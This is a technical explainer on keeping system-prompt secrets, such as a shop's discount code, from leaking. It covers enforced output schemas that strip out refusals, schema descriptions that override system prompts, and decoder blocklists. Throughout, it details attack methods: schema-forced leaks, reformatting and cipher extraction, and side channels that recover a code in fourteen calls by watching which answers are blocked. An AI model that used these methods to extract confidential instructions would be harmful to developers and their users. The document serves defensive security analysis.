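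| Token | p, from the model | Allowed? | q, after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| I | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| 4831 | 0.02 | yes | 0.40 |
| 1234 | 0.02 | yes | 0.40 |
| 0000 | 0.01 | yes | 0.20 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.05. With the mask, the decoder discards the other 95%, which would have protected the code, and divides the allowed tokens' probabilities by Z. This raises the chance that the answer contains the real code from 2% to 40%, even though the model computes the same probabilities as it would without the mask.

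In the other 60% of cases, the answer contains an invented number in the form of a code. The mask determines the value's form, but the model still determines how likely each value is. If training had reduced the probability of 4831 to zero, the caller would always get an invented number.

The more likely a refusal was, the more the mask can change the outcome. If a set of allowed tokens had total probability a before the mask, it has probability a/Z afterwards, where Z is the original probability of all allowed tokens. The increase is a(1 − Z)/Z, which is at most 1 − Z because a is at most Z. If a model would refuse 1% of the time, the mask can change the probability of a leak at this step by at most one percentage point. If it would refuse 95% of the time, the limit is 95 points. Tests in ordinary conversation are therefore a poor guide to how a model that nearly always refuses will behave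 under an enforced schema, and a careful developer would pick that kind of model.

Le measures the same effect over a whole answer by adding up −log Z for every step. The sum is zero if the schema allows everything the model might have written, and it grows without limit as the allowed tokens become less likely.

The schema in this example doesn't allow a refusal because its only field is a number. A free-text field would allow one, since "Sorry, I can't share that" is valid text. Fields that accept only numbers, yes or no, or a fixed list of options force an answer. Researchers have also used hostile schemas to make models comply with dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse.

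### What models write when they have no answer

A model that must fill a field may invent the value. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often this happens with questions that have no answer. In the main test, thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to a social-media post. They saw the post and its number of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply. Usman, an independent researcher, asked for the answer in three forms: prose, a JSON schema that also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, and a JSON schema that required a concrete value in every field. The schemas were part of the request, and the decoder did not enforce them. Each model answered at least 40 times in each form. The table shows the percentage of answers with invented reactions.

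| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine open models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost always reported the lack of evidence when answering in prose but never did when the schema had no place for it. Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent things, but this conclusion relies heavily on one model. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise the rate much. With a schema, Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often and Haiku invented none.

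Haiku and Opus kept their fabrication rates low by breaking the schema. When it required concrete values, Haiku refused in prose all 40 times, and Opus refused 39 times out of 53. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, Opus reported insufficient data in a JSON format it had made up. Enforcing the schema would have blocked all of these responses. GPT-5.5 was able to report missing data within the schema when a field accepted any text. In the field for a customer quotation, it wrote in all 20 trials that none was available. But it invented the customer's mood all 20 times, in a field that accepted only a fixed list of options.

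Usman tested five open models under an enforced schema, and they invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials. The rate was 100% when the schema accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In about 200 such trials, no model gave either answer in the three fields that described the reaction, although two models did so 12 times in total in a less important field. But the same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so there were few refusals for the mask to remove. Usman did not test Haiku or Opus under an enforced schema, which would have removed their refusals.

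The part of the study most like protecting a secret is also the smallest. Usman added a system instruction not to infer what people felt, and ran six models ten times each with the required fields. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or two versions of Gemma 4. It stopped Phi-4 from inventing anything, and Opus avoided doing so with or without it. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With ten trials, even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so this shows that a schema can override a system instruction, but not how often.

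*PhantomFill* measures fabrication, and its rates are not leak rates because the models had nothing to reveal. But a rule against disclosing the discount code is an instruction in the system prompt, like the rule against inferring feelings, and a required field could plausibly override it too.

It is less clear what the model would then write. When Usman included the transcript of the customer's call, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so they used the information they had. But they had no instruction to keep the transcript secret. A model trained to protect a code might fill the field with another number, and a caller who saw 4831 once could not tell whether it was the real code. But he could repeat the request and compare the answers with those from a rehearsal on his own copy of the assistant.

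### Field names and descriptions as instructions

Whoever writes a schema also chooses the words in it. Field names reach the model when the decoder writes them into the answer. The schema can also include a description of each field, which the provider may add to the model's input.

Le tested the field name that asks for step-by-step reasoning on seven small open models. On a school mathematics test, five models improved and two got worse, and all seven effects were statistically clear. On a harder mathematics test, only two of the seven effects were clear, and both were negative. The effect also depended on the rest of the input. Llama-3.2-3B got worse when the instruction appeared only in the field name, but gained 8 percentage points when the schema description in the prompt also contained it. The effect of a field name on a particular model is therefore hard to predict.

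In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested the descriptions in an output schema by making them contradict the system prompt. Models had to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories by how each message was argued, for example with the conclusion before the reason. The categories had made-up names, such as "tomil", so models needed the definitions to know what they meant. The system prompt gave the correct definitions, while the schema's descriptions attached the same definitions to the wrong names.

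Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% with the system prompt alone to 7.1% when a schema contradicted it. Guessing would give 25%, so Haiku was evidently following the schema over the system prompt, not just confused by the contradiction. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, or to 76% when it could reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 5 and 7 points, GPT-4.1 lost 3, and GPT-5.4 did not get worse.

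Lin concludes that schema descriptions have no fixed place in an instruction hierarchy. Providers train models to rank instructions by whether they come from the developer or the user, and a schema doesn't obviously belong to either. According to *Structured outputs*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude automatically receives an additional system prompt that explains the expected format. If that prompt repeats the schema's descriptions, a caller who supplies the schema in effect writes part of a system prompt.

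Neither Le nor Lin tested whether models keep secrets. Their tasks had correct answers, and Lin's contradiction was about what some words meant, not what the model was allowed to disclose. A model might follow a schema's definition of a category and still refuse to reveal the discount code when a description in the schema tells it to. But a developer who has tested her confidentiality instruction only against chat messages doesn't know whether the model would still follow it when a schema contains conflicting instructions.

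### What providers have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model refuse a request that comes with an enforced schema. Because a refusal might not fit the schema, OpenAI's response includes a separate refusal field when the model declines for safety reasons. Anthropic gives the refusal precedence over the schema and marks it with a stop reason, a label for why the output ended. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this label appears when classifiers, programs that look for possible policy violations, intervene while the answer is streaming. The refusal therefore does not depend on which tokens the mask allows, so in the toy example the provider could stop the answer even though the schema permits only four digits.

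Both companies describe these refusals as a safety measure. A classifier that looks for dangerous content probably wouldn't block a four-digit number, and it couldn't distinguish the code 4831 from an order number without information that the code is secret. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also warns that a refusal may arrive after part of the answer, and advises recipients to discard that part. An attacker who receives the stream directly can keep it, and it may already contain all four digits of the code.

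One kind of refusal does protect hidden text. Anthropic may refuse a request that asks Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, even if the instruction is in a schema field. Anthropic warns developers whose requests fail that the wording that triggers this refusal can also be in a system prompt or a tool description. So a provider can apply a confidentiality rule to schemas as well as to chat messages. But Anthropic knows in advance what kind of text it wants to protect here, and a provider would need to know the same about a developer's secret.

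Providers also limit the schemas they accept. Anthropic rejects minimum or maximum values for numbers and recursive schemas, in which a structure can contain copies of itself. It allows at most 24 optional fields per request and stops if preparing the schema takes more than 180 seconds. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 options across all fixed lists. It also makes every field required, so a field can be left empty only if the schema's author allows an empty value. Anthropic attributes its limits to the time it takes to turn a schema into a mask, and OpenAI gives performance and technical reasons for the features it leaves out. None of these limits would stop the caller in the toy example, since both companies accept simple patterns such as "four digits".

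Some older interfaces also let the caller steer the answer by writing its opening words for the model to continue. If the answer already began as though the model had agreed, a refusal became a less natural continuation. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that runs AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support letting the caller write the opening. Anthropic also doesn't allow it in requests with a JSON schema. But a caller who can supply a schema can still put his own words into the answer, as the name of a field or as the only value a field accepts, and the model must continue from them.

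Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* announces a related restriction. Developers can give a model tools, such as a search function, which it uses by writing a structured request. With some models, the caller can require such a request in place of an ordinary reply, but Opus 5.5 rejects that setting. Anthropic may have had technical reasons, but the change leaves the model free to answer in prose, including with a refusal.

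The most direct remedy for the shop is for the developer to write the schema herself, include a way to decline in every field, and reject any format settings in a customer's request. Customers could still ask for a format in their messages, but they couldn't remove the model's option to refuse. If she does accept schemas from callers, forbidding the string "4831" doesn't fully solve the problem, because a caller's schema can conflict with that rule and leave the decoder with no permitted output.

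## Can the decoder stop the secret from being written out?

The decoder can stop the secret from being written out, if that means copied character for character. The secret goes on a blocklist, and the decoder masks any token that would complete it. The decoder enforces a schema the same way, but the blocklist rule allows nearly everything. For the shop, the list has one entry, 4831.

### Following a forbidden string from token to token

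Setting the probability of the token "4831" to zero does not stop the model from writing the code. Many vocabularies have no such token, and even if one exists, the model can write the same text in pieces. A four-character string can be cut in three places, so it can be split into tokens in 2³ = 8 ways, from the whole code to four single digits. The code can also begin or end inside a larger token, as when "14" and "831" produce 14831. Banning all the pieces would stop the assistant from writing many ordinary prices and dates.

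The decoder therefore has to follow the text itself, using a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines an automaton as a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state q₀ and a set F of acceptable final states. For the shop's blocklist, the state is the number of characters at the end of the text so far that match the beginning of 4831. So Q = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, q₀ = 0 and F = {0, 1, 2, 3}. State 4 means the code is complete. The function δ is as follows.

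| State | The text ends with | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the code | 1 after "4", otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 after "8", 1 after "4", otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 3 after "3", 1 after "4", otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 483 | 4 after "1", 1 after "4", otherwise 0 |

A "4" always leads back to state 1 because it could be the start of a new copy, as in 4834831.

Before picking each token, the decoder runs each candidate's characters through the automaton, starting from the current state. It masks a candidate if the automaton reaches state 4, even partway through the token. Suppose the answer so far ends in "48", so the automaton is in state 2.

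| Candidate token | States it passes through | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3, 4 | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes |
| 30 | 3, 0 | yes |
| 4831 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes |
| comma | 0 | yes |

If the decoder picks "3", the automaton moves to state 3, and the next mask removes every token that begins with "1". If the decoder picks the comma instead, the automaton returns to state 0 and "31" is allowed again.

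*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the decoder tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. A blocklist can require much less computation. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), which covers lists of permitted strings, notes that the allowed tokens depend only on the automaton's state, not on the rest of the text. The shop's decoder can therefore compute four masks in advance, one for each of the states 0 to 3, and look up the right one at each step. Running the automaton on bytes instead of characters also handles emoji and other symbols that the vocabulary splits between tokens.

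Longer lists work the same way. The combined machine, called an Aho–Corasick automaton, needs at most one state for each character on the list, plus the start state. Rules about patterns can require far more states. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives the example of a rule that the k-th token from the end must be one of certain keywords. The number of states in an automaton like the shop's then grows in proportion to 2^k, which is about a million for k = 20.

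### What the mask guarantees

No answer can contain a listed string, whatever the caller asks. The automaton reaches state 4 exactly when the text ends in the code, 4831. For the code to appear in an answer, some token would have to supply its last character, and the decoder gives every such token a probability of zero. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so the guarantee also covers models that nobody has tested.

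Training a model to refuse gives no such guarantee. If a well-trained model writes the code in one out of 1,000 attempts, a caller who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting it. With the mask, the chance is still zero. Every capture in the October audit of 363 models contained the exact code, so a working blocklist would have prevented all 300, including those obtained by asking for French, since a random code stays the same in translation. It would also have stopped the refusals that quoted the code they were meant to protect. But the attacker had no reason to ask for the code in another form, because asking for the plain form nearly always worked.

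To reliably block a token, the decoder has to set its probability to exactly zero. *Antislop* (2025), a method for suppressing overused phrases, lets a user choose a ban strength s between 0 and 1 and multiplies the unwanted token's probability by 10^(−10s). At s = 0.2, a token with probability 0.99 drops to 0.0099. At s = 1, the factor is one in ten billion, which *Antislop* treats as effectively a complete ban. That is enough for ordinary writing, but if a caller's schema masks every other token, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the banned token a probability of 1. If the banned token's probability were exactly zero, no token would be permitted and the decoder would have to stop.

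The guarantee also depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The decoder must match the text in the form in which the caller receives it. In JSON, a numeric code can stand for any character in a text value, and the caller's software turns it back into the character. A web page may likewise hide formatting marks placed between two digits. An automaton that reads only the raw answer would miss the code in both cases.
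- The automaton must cover every route to the caller, including tool requests that he can see. If the caller may supply the opening words of an answer, the automaton has to read those first. Even then, one answer can end in "48" and the next begin with "31".
- The caller must have no way to switch the mask off. His own format settings may add restrictions but must not replace the blocklist, and any backup model has to use it too.
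- The list must be current. A developer who changes the discount code in the prompt and forgets the blocklist has no protection.

### Blocking a whole prompt

The developer could also protect the three paragraphs of instructions by listing every run of n consecutive words. A 600-word prompt has 596 runs of five words. The code needs its own entry because the answer "4831" shares only one word with the prompt.

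Researchers first used this kind of mask on training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from and can reproduce long passages of it, which creates privacy and copyright problems. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a decoder called MemFree that removes any token that would complete a listed sequence of ten tokens. Their list contained the sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed entry but sometimes flags an unlisted one, here about 1% of the time. (A system prompt is small enough for an exact list.)

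They tested MemFree on passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Without it, the model reproduced more than 12,000 passages verbatim, and with it only four. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and so were not on the list. The mask therefore did exactly what it promised. (MemFree compares tokens instead of text, however, so in principle it could miss a listed passage that the model split into tokens differently.)

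The choice of n involves a trade-off. With a small n, the mask blocks common phrases. A shop's prompt could easily contain "if you have any questions", which the assistant will need, and the developer may have put other sentences in the prompt for the assistant to repeat. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard tests against their list. They found that 89% of the summaries of US bills contained a listed sequence, often part of a law's title, compared with only 6% of a set of simple everyday sentences. For one Russian test, the figure was almost 100%. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English and cuts Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens cover much less text in Russian. These figures are a worst case, since a model can often give a good answer in other words.

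*Don't Say It!* (2026) provides an extreme case from models playing Taboo, the game of describing a word without using certain related words. For one Italian target word, the forbidden list included an idiom that contains the words for "for" and "the". A program that converted the list into forbidden tokens in advance blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. Another version instead checked each word as the model generated it. Its 194 outputs, which averaged about 19 words, had no recorded violations.

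A larger n lets more of the prompt through, because a copy passes the filter if it differs from the original in one word out of every n. With n = 5, the copy can keep 80% of the words. With n = 10, it can keep 90%, which is enough for Zhang and colleagues to count it as a successful extraction.

### Masks compared with filters on the finished answer

A filter outside the model can enforce the same rule by checking each answer before the customer sees it. A developer who rents her model can install one herself.

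The main objection to filters is that they can act too late when an answer is streamed, meaning that the customer sees it as the model generates it. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, argues that filters detect personal data only after generation, so the data can leak before they act. A filter that has to judge the whole answer does have this problem, because it must either let text through unchecked or make the customer wait until the model has finished. But for a fixed string, the developer can run the blocklist automaton on the outgoing text and hold back only the characters that might be the start of the code. For 4831, that is never more than three characters, so the delay is negligible and the code cannot get out before the filter detects it.

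Masks add little delay. Ippolito and colleagues measured 49.8 milliseconds for 10,000 lookups on one processor core. A 50-token answer needed about 42 lookups, so the mask added roughly a fifth of a millisecond.

A more important difference is what happens when the code is about to appear. The mask intervenes at the last moment. If the model has begun "Your code is 483", the decoder removes the "1", and the answer might end in 4830. The caller then has a wrong code with three correct digits, and at most ten candidates to try at the checkout. A filter that discards the whole answer gives away none of the digits directly, so for a short secret it is the better choice in this respect. (What the caller learns from the fact that something was blocked is a separate problem.)

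The filter can also have the model generate another answer instead of returning an empty one. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out that it fails when the model is too confident. If 95% of the answers contain the code, it takes 20 attempts on average to get one that doesn't, and if the decoder always picks the most probable token, every attempt gives the same result. *Antislop* has an intermediate solution. When a banned phrase appears, the decoder goes back to where the phrase began and makes its first token less likely. For the shop's code, setting that token's probability to zero and holding back the text until it has been checked would remove the "483" as well.

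Both methods have false positives. An eight-digit order number has five places where 4831 could occur, so about one in 2,000 random order numbers contains it. A filter would withhold the answer, while a mask would silently change the number, which is probably worse because the customer has no reason to doubt the new one. A random 16-character key hardly ever appears by accident, so a blocklist suits long credentials better than short codes.

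### What gets past a perfect blocklist

Blocking a string doesn't block other ways of expressing the same content, and a model often produces one of these without being prompted to. When Ippolito and colleagues used MemFree, most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes to pass. The results were on average clearly less similar to the original text, but some were still close copies, especially lists of numbers. The same researchers tested GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot still sometimes produced near copies that differed from the original only in capitalisation, spacing or small errors. This doesn't require any intention to evade the filter, because when a rule removes the most probable continuation, the next most probable one is often a trivial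 variant of it.

Jon, Varis and colleagues observed a similar effect in translation software in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. When they banned an expression from the Czech output, it sometimes appeared with a different grammatical ending. A developer can list the other endings too, or match word stems as *Don't Say It!* does, but this only covers the variations she has thought of.

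A caller can also ask for the secret in a different form. Ippolito and colleagues got Copilot to reproduce a well-known function that its filter normally blocked by giving it a beginning with French variable names. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried the same idea on system prompts, against a filter that checked for five-word sequences shared by the output and the prompt. The filter cut the success rate of their original attack, which relied on verbatim copying, to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Vicuna. They then asked three models either to put a symbol between the words or to encode the text with a simple cipher. The table gives the percentage of prompts they recovered, averaged over three collections of prompts.

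| Model | Original attack, no filter | Reformatting attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68 | 0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 94 | 35 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95 | 72 |

Most of the attack's success came from the separators, because none of the three models could apply the cipher properly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filter becomes less useful as models get better at following instructions. Three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, but the mechanism is plausible, since a model can leak an encoded prompt only if it can do the encoding.

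In 2025 Jawad and Brunel compared the five-word filter with their optimised suffix and found the same weakness in newer models. The figures below are the percentages of attempts that a judge model rated as revealing the prompt's meaning, averaged over two collections of 30 prompts.

| Model | Request | No defence | Filter | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | as published | 32 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
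| GPT-5-mini | in another language | 30 | 27 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | as published | 50.5 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | in another language | 48 | 38.5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | as published | 23.5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | in another language | 16 | 10.5 | 2 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter worked better than the suffix as long as nobody asked for a translation. On GPT-5-mini, the filter was weak even against the unchanged requests, because that model rarely copied its prompt and mostly leaked it in reworded form. Without any defence, only 2% to 4% of the attempts recovered at least 90% of the prompt's text in order, although the judge found its meaning in 22% to 42%. The suffix protected the meaning much better on this model, even though it guarantees nothing and the filter's rule is certain to hold. A developer can use both.

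She could also extend the blocklist for 4831 with the reversed digits, the number in words in twenty languages and a few common encodings. But a caller can make up a new substitution in his message, and a capable model will apply it, so a finite list of strings cannot cover every possible code.

### Personal data and "provable" privacy

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, applies masking to data whose exact content the developer doesn't know in advance, such as email addresses, US social security numbers and credit card numbers. Its decoder keeps a rolling window of recent text, compares it with patterns for each type of data, and masks tokens that would extend a match. The paper describes the result as "provable privacy guarantees".

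The method can support the narrower claim that no answer contains text matching one of the patterns, provided that the window is at least as long as the longest possible match and the mask acts before the match is complete. This is the blocklist guarantee with patterns in place of fixed strings, and it has the same limits. A card number spelled out in words doesn't match a pattern for digits, and names and medical diagnoses have no characteristic form to match. In tests with 14 types of personal data, which included rewritten contexts, the paper reports substantially less leakage, whereas a proof of privacy for all 14 types would have implied none.

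Patterns also match data regardless of whose it is. Unless the developer made an exception, the decoder would block the shop's own support address along with a stranger's. The corresponding pattern for a discount code is any four digits in a row, so an assistant under that rule couldn't write a year or a typical order number.

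## Can a blocked or refused answer reveal the secret?

A blocklist containing only 4831 treats that number differently from the other 9,999 possible codes, and a caller who can observe the difference learns the code. Suppose he asks the shop's assistant to list all four-digit numbers in order. The mask lets the model write 4830 and 4832 but never 4831, so the list skips the code. The model would probably make other mistakes in such a long list, but they would vary between attempts, while the gap at 4831 would recur.

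He doesn't even need a complete list. If the assistant wrote four-digit numbers at random, with all permitted ones equally likely, about 10,000 · e^(−n/10,000) permitted numbers would still be missing after n numbers. For n = 100,000 that is 0.45 on average, so more often than not, 4831 would be the only one missing. (Real models prefer some numbers to others, so simple counting would take longer.)

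### Finding the code in fourteen calls

A caller who can supply an enforced schema needs far fewer answers. He can define a field whose only allowed value is a list of half the candidate codes, separated by commas. The decoder can produce that list unless it contains 4831, so each call halves the number of candidates, and fourteen calls always suffice.

| Call | Codes the answer must contain | Result | Candidates left |
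|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000–4999 | blocked | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0000–2499 | allowed | 2,500 |
| 3 | 2500–3749 | allowed | 1,250 |
| 4 | 3750–4374 | allowed | 625 |
| 5 | 4375–4686 | allowed | 313 |
| 6 | 4687–4842 | blocked | 156 |
| 7–12 | six smaller ranges | one blocked, five allowed | 3 |
| 13 | 4830 | allowed | 2 |
| 14 | 4831 | blocked | 1 |

The model has no influence on these results because the schema determines the whole text, so the test is as reliable as the blocklist. A developer who removes the code from the system prompt but leaves it on the blocklist still reveals it.

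A provider might not accept a text with 5,000 codes in it, but a size limit doesn't protect the secret much. If only 500 codes fit, the caller needs at most 19 calls to find the right group of 500 and nine more to find the code within it.

Longer secrets are much safer if the rule reacts only to the whole string, because no caller can list a useful share of all the strings of 16 letters and digits. If the rule reacted to any three consecutive characters of the secret, a caller who knew three could find the next one in at most six calls by halving the candidates each time, since there are 62 possible characters and 2⁶ = 64. The remaining 13 characters would take at most 78 calls. A filter that blocks any five consecutive words of a system prompt has the same weakness, because a caller who has guessed four of the words can test candidates for the fifth.

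### A schema and a blocklist together

A decoder that enforces both the caller's schema and the blocklist may only produce outputs that fit the schema and don't contain the code 4831. It can track both rules by running the schema's automaton and the blocklist's automaton side by side. If every output that fits the schema contains the code, the decoder has no valid output.

The response the caller gets then depends on the software. A decoder that checks the intersection in advance rejects the schema with an error. One that doesn't look ahead starts writing and cannot continue after "483", because the schema allows only "1" next and the blocklist forbids it. The caller then receives an error or a truncated answer. The truncated answer is worse for the shop because it may end with the first three digits of the code.

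Preventing errors alone doesn't keep the code secret. Suppose the schema permits two texts, one containing the lower half of the codes and the other containing the upper half. The blocklist rules out exactly one of them, so the other is always allowed and every call succeeds. But the decoder always returns the half that doesn't contain the code, so the caller again needs only fourteen calls to find it.

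### Filters that reveal training data

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, developed the elimination argument for filters that stop language models from repeating their training data. If the filter is perfect and the model writes a passage, that passage can't be in the training data. If the model doesn't write the passage, it's harder to conclude that the passage is in the training data, because the model may simply have given it a low probability. The researchers therefore repeated the passage in the request until a model without a filter would almost certainly have continued it. If the model still didn't, the filter had probably blocked it.

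The researchers tried the method on GitHub's Copilot, using code that programmers had added to a popular open-source project on known dates. Copilot's filter blocked none of the sampled code from after October 2021, but it blocked some of the earlier code. The researchers concluded that GitHub had last collected training data that month.

Their other experiment is closer to the case of a hidden credential. They gave three GPT-Neo models a mask that blocked every 20-token sequence in the training data, and added 1,000 private keys that the models had never seen to the mask's blocklist. A private key is a long random string that a computer uses to prove its identity. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the researchers tested possible next tokens, kept those that the mask seemed to block, and continued from there. A wrong choice soon led to a point where the mask blocked no continuation,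 so they could discard it.

They recovered about 90% of the keys, using 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which makes sense because the keys were in the filter, not the model. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, training a model with a formal privacy guarantee would not prevent this attack.

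Tests of output filters can easily miss such leaks. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran an adaptive attacker against nine configurations, and a filter that blocked text from the system prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model alone eventually failed. But the researchers counted leaks by searching for exact text, which is also what the filter searched for, so a score of zero was close to inevitable. They did not measure what an attacker could infer from the blocked answers. They do report that their attacker got information out of some of the other defences by observing how refusals changed with the request. (Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for such systems.)

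### Models that refuse selectively

Even without a filter, a model can reveal a secret in the same way if it has learned to avoid the secret more than similar text. The appendix to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes a small test of this. The researchers asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. In one condition, they added "Hpw", the first three characters of the secret code, and in another they added the same letters in lower case. They ran each condition 20 times per model. The table shows how many times each model refused, counting answers that left out only the added string as refusals.

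| Model | Random strings only | With "Hpw" | With "hpw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MiMo's replies sometimes said that the last item overlapped with information it had to keep confidential, which confirmed the caller's guess. DeepSeek's refusals gave no reason but revealed the same information. With 20 trials per condition, the difference between "Hpw" and the random list is too large to plausibly be due to chance for either model. The difference between MiMo's responses to upper and lower case could easily be due to chance.

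A caller would need to repeat each question because these refusals are irregular. At DeepSeek's refusal rate, a correct fragment would escape refusal five times in a row about 3% of the time. Nobody recovered a whole code this way. The researchers tested only one fragment of one code and present the result as a single case. Other fragments might produce different rates.

Gemini repeated a piece of its own secret in all 20 trials. This was the safest response because the caller learned nothing from it: he had supplied that piece himself, and Gemini returned it like every other item on his list. A developer who tested for leaks by searching the answers for pieces of the secret would have wrongly counted 20 leaks.

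The experiments with random numbers by Fairoze and colleagues give stronger evidence that avoidance reveals secrets. They define a model's suppression of an N-digit secret as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N),

where P(secret) is the secret's share of the N-digit numbers the model writes. It is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 if it never appears. A perfect blocklist makes it 1.

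When the researchers put several numbers in the context, their reader model could recover only the protected one. Across eight models, those with stronger suppression generally leaked more (rank correlation 0.95). Most of that correlation comes from the contrast between models that leaked a lot and models that barely leaked, so it is weak evidence about the order among the models that leaked most.

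The wording of the developer's instruction also mattered. On Claude Opus 4.6, the reader model got 5% of the digits right when the instruction was one line and 64% when it was a long, emphatic policy, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the number almost completely under every wording. So on some models, a stronger instruction to protect the code makes it easier to infer, even though it may make a direct request less likely to succeed.

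In one of the stories that Holtzman and West collected, a model told to actively hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

### Hiding the block

If the developer used one error message for every failure, the caller couldn't tell whether the blocklist, a faulty schema or an overloaded server caused the error. But he could still tell failure from success, which is enough to identify the code. Random failures would only slow him down, because he could repeat each call and a permitted text would eventually succeed, while a forbidden one never would. Even if half of all permitted calls failed at random, ten attempts per question would identify the code with more than 98% reliability, in at most 140 calls.

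The time an answer takes can also depend on the secret. If the shop's filter silently requests a new answer whenever the code appears, that reply takes longer. When answers are streamed, a filter that holds back text only when it might be the start of the code will pause after "4", "48" or "483", and a caller with precise enough timing can look for those pauses. The developer can avoid this by always holding back the last three characters.

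*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for strengthening a system that controls how AI agents pass data around, describes a related leak. If a secret number determines how many times an agent repeats a harmless action, anyone who can read the access log can learn the number by counting the repetitions. The proposal suggests capping the repetitions or combining them into one action.

Rate limits help against attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries, like the one on the private keys, but few would prevent an attack that needs only fourteen. Locking a caller out after his third blocked answer is only slightly better. He can divide the codes into 22 groups and test one group at a time until the decoder blocks one, then divide the blocked group into 22 and repeat, for three rounds in all. Since 22³ = 10,648, this finds the code in at most 63 calls with no more than three blocked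 answers. A blocked answer is more useful to the developer as an alarm, if she changes the code before the caller has finished.

### Rules that do not depend on the secret

Database researchers have dealt with the same problem. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that receives questions about private data and either answers each one or replies "Denied". Suppose a user has learned that the highest of three salaries is 90,000 and now asks for the higher of the first two. If that is also 90,000, the auditor can safely answer. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that the third person earns 90,000, so the auditor denies the request, but the user can infer the same fact from the denial.

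In 2005 Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor uses only what the user already knows to decide whether to answer a new question, without looking at the true answer. The user could have predicted any denial, so he learns nothing from it. Biskup and Weibert, who study databases that protect facts by refusing to answer, also assume that the user knows which facts are protected and how the program decides. Under that assumption, the program's refusals must always leave it possible that a protected fact is false.

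A mask meets this requirement if it would be the same for every possible code. For example, the shop could forbid all four-digit numbers. The fourteen-call test would then fail at every step, whatever the code was, and the caller would learn only that the shop forbids four-digit numbers.

This also blocks years and most order numbers. The developer could block fewer numbers by choosing only 4831 and a fixed set of random decoys. A caller could then find out which numbers are blocked, but not which one is the secret.

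| Numbers blocked | Share of four-digit numbers lost | Caller's chance with one guess | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | certain | 13.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

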